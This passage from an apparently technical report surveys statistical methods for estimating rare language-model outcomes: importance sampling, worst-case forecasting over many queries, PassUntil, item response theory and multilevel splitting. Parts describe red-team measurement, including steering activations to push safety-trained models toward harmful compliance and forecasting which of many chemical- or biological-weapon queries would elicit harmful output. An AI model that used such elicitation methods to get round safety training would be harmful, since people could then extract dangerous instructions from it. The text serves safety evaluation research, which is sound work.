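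In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same benchmark and found that both search methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The recombination method gave no zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates.

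Later work studied repeated attempts at a fixed prompt, the setting that p describes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-trained models would comply with each of 313 harmful requests. They built each proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards compliance. The method matched plain sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

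That comparison left out every request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 plain samples. For one of the models, Olmo 3 7B, fewer than a fifth of the requests produced any. The method assigns values to the excluded requests, such as 5 × 10^(−12) for one request to Phi-4, but plain sampling can't check these estimates. The method can also return exactly zero, as it did for the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, even though a harmless-looking rewording had an estimated probability of 14%.

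Long outputs make the weights unstable. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so a 5% discrepancy at every token grows to a factor of about 11 over 50 tokens and about 40 billion over 500. A few samples with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues limited this problem by training the proposal to produce the rare event while penalising it for departing from the original model. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10^(−8) and 10^(−7), about 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Including the training of the proposal, the method needed about 950 times less computation. For a more common event, with a probability of 0.0026, it needed about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling.

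Estimating such small probabilities to within a factor of ten is impressive, but it can still leave a forecast very uncertain. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%.

A more serious danger is that the proposal may rarely produce one way of succeeding. For example, an evaluator might add a hint to a hard mathematics problem and use the hinted model as the proposal. If half of the original model's rare successes come from a different method, which the hint makes no more likely, a few thousand samples will usually give an estimate near p/2. The formula is still right on average, because the other method would very occasionally appear with a huge weight. Until it does, the weights look stable, so the evaluator can't detect the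 problem from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't guarantee that the proposal covers successes not yet sampled. Their tests used target tokens and a profanity score in outputs of at most 50 tokens, which is very different from the reasoning needed to solve a hard problem.

### Forecasting over more queries

Jones and colleagues used very small probabilities for a different kind of extrapolation. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be. They call a query's p, here the probability that it produces a harmful output, its elicitation probability.

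A language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues used token probabilities to compute how likely each query was to produce a single specified harmful sentence. This took little compute and gave every query a positive probability, but it didn't count responses that gave the same instructions in a different word order.

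Jones and colleagues then converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to the point where the share is 1/N, where N is the number of queries expected in deployment.

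The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a p of e^(−16), about one in 9 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of e^(−8), about one in 3,000, the factor is 2. The forecast p is then e^(−4), or 1.8%, for the worst query in 10,000 and e^(−2), or 14%, for the worst in 100,000.

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were large. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Each line was fitted to only ten points, so the result depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. In a separate experiment on choosing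 between two query-writing models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially when they extrapolated further.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting how many of 100 to 500 sampled outputs contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later replaced the single-sentence probability with importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated to a set only about twice as large.

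None of this forecasts pass@k at a large k. Each new query brings its own p, and the danger comes from the highest values. Pass@k involves repeated attempts at a fixed set of problems, so every p stays the same and the share left unsolved depends on the lowest values. Suppose the model reliably solves ten of 1,000 problems. The ten highest scores are the same whether the other 990 problems are impossible or each have a p of one in a million. After a million attempts at each problem, coverage would be 1% in the first case and about 64% in the second.

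### Sampling until a success comes

The most direct way to remove a zero is to keep sampling. Hu and colleagues call their version PassUntil. The evaluator samples a problem until r attempts have succeeded, notes the total number of attempts K, and estimates p as

r/K

If a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its success rate p is r divided by the number of attempts. The expected number of attempts is r/p, so a problem with a p of 1 in 100,000 needs about 100,000 attempts on average for one success. To limit computation, Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at around 100,000 attempts.

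The estimate is rough when r is this small. If the first success comes on attempt 10,000, the 95% interval for p runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,700. If the second success comes on that attempt, the interval narrows to about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,800. Stopping at a success also pushes the estimate up, as in the jailbreak data. When r = 2 and p = 0.01, the estimate averages 0.019. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias if r is at least 2 and there is no limit on attempts. An evaluator who fits a distribution to the whole set with the exact likelihood doesn't need this correction.

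A problem that reaches the limit of 100,000 attempts with no success is still a censored zero count, with a p below about 0.00003 by the rule of three. Under the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution from earlier examples, sampling each problem until its first success or the limit takes about 6,100 attempts on average. About 4% of problems reach the limit, and they use 70% of the attempts. The adaptive sampling of Kazdan and colleagues avoids this because no single problem can use the whole budget.

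### Borrowing from other models

When a model has never solved a problem, other models' results on that problem can help estimate its success rate. A rate of one in a billion is hard to believe if smaller or older models have occasionally solved the problem, and more plausible if far stronger models have all failed. This inference assumes that problems are hard for different models for the same reasons.

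Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can predict a model's success rate on problems where it had no observed successes. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. The evaluator estimates difficulties from other models' results and ability from the new model's results on the easier problems, then uses both to predict p for each zero-count problem. This prediction can be the centre of a prior, with some spread to allow for differences between this model and the others.

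The spread of the prediction matters as much as its centre. Suppose the predicted p is 0.001, and the true log-odds typically differ from the prediction by 2. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds puts p between 0.00002 and 0.05 with 95% probability. The 100 failures would make the upper part of this range less likely, but the lower end comes entirely from the assumed spread and shape of the distribution.

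The simplest formula, which gives every problem the same slope, also fits poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats safe responses as correct answers and fits a slope for each prompt, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. Within each of eight benchmarks, the slopes varied about tenfold, and statistical tests rejected a common slope. These differences greatly change the estimate when a model's ability is far below a problem's difficulty. For a model 3 units below, p is 18% with a slope of 0.5 and 3 in 10 million with a slope of 5.

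In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether a task's difficulty can be predicted without running any model on it. They fitted difficulties on four coding benchmarks, then learned to predict them from each task's description, reference solution, tests and code repository. On tasks held out of the fit, the predictions beat a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. Ge and colleagues also cite a finding that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so human completion time may be another guide.

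Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so cubing every prediction would turn 0.01 into one in a million but leave the AUC unchanged. A good score therefore shows that the method can rank tasks, which helps in deciding which ones to attempt more times, but a forecast at large k requires the value of p. Their main analysis of Terminal-Bench also reduced several attempts at each task to a majority result, so an agent that succeeded once in five tries counted as failing. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937, but for difficulties tested on the same results they were fitted to, not for predictions about new tasks.

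How well difficulty estimates transfer between models also depends on the benchmark. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) excluded the target model's family when estimating difficulties, so that closely related models wouldn't make prediction too easy. With a few of the target's own responses added, item response theory predicted its overall score about as well as, or better than, the plain sample average on legal, medical and mathematics questions. On the translation benchmark WMT-14, it did much worse than every other method.

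An accurate overall score does not determine how success rates are distributed near zero. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) builds a prior from public results for 301 models, with an overall mean success rate of 0.507. A mean near one half is compatible with both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.01, 0.01), which give opposite forecasts for a problem with no observed successes.

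The most promising source for a prior is a closely related model. Hariri and colleagues suggest using a full-precision model's results as a prior for its compressed version, or a base model's for a fine-tuned one. This is probably safer for compressed models, because developers may fine-tune a model specifically to change the success rates in question, as when they train it to refuse harmful requests.

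Hu and colleagues give the strongest evidence of transfer within a family. They trained a series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters with the same design and data, and used PassUntil to measure success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 in the small ones. On a code-writing benchmark, ln(−ln p) fell linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the smaller models' results predicted the largest model's score with a deviation of 0.05%. An evaluator could extend such a line to smaller models to estimate their p on a problem that only larger models in the series have solved. But on some other tasks success accelerated with size and no straight line fitted, and few evaluators have such a uniform series of models.

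### Partial credit

An attempt that fails may still have got most of the way. Multilevel splitting, the technique that Parulekar and Liu adapted, uses this by dividing a rare success into stages and multiplying the chances of passing each one. Suppose an agent reaches the first milestone of a task in 10% of attempts, goes on to the second in 5% of those, and finishes in 2% of the attempts that get that far. Then

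p = 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The evaluator saves the agent's state at each milestone and restarts from there, so a few hundred attempts per stage can be enough. The saved states must be a fair sample of the states in which the agent reaches the milestone, because some will be much closer to success than others. Every success must also pass through all the milestones, because an agent that sometimes finishes by a shortcut has a higher overall success rate than the product of the stage success rates.

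Using partial scores without restarts requires a stronger assumption. If a model's programs pass each of ten tests half the time and the results are independent, about one program in 1,000 passes all ten. But if the model's only way of passing the ninth test breaks the tenth, no program passes all ten, even with the same average partial score.

Evaluators can check any of these priors on attempts they already have. With 100 attempts at each problem, they can hold out the last 90 and test whether the prior predicts how many of the problems with no success in the first 10 are solved at least once in the other 90. This checks the size of the predicted success rates as well as how the prior ranks the problems, but only for rates down to about 1 in 100.
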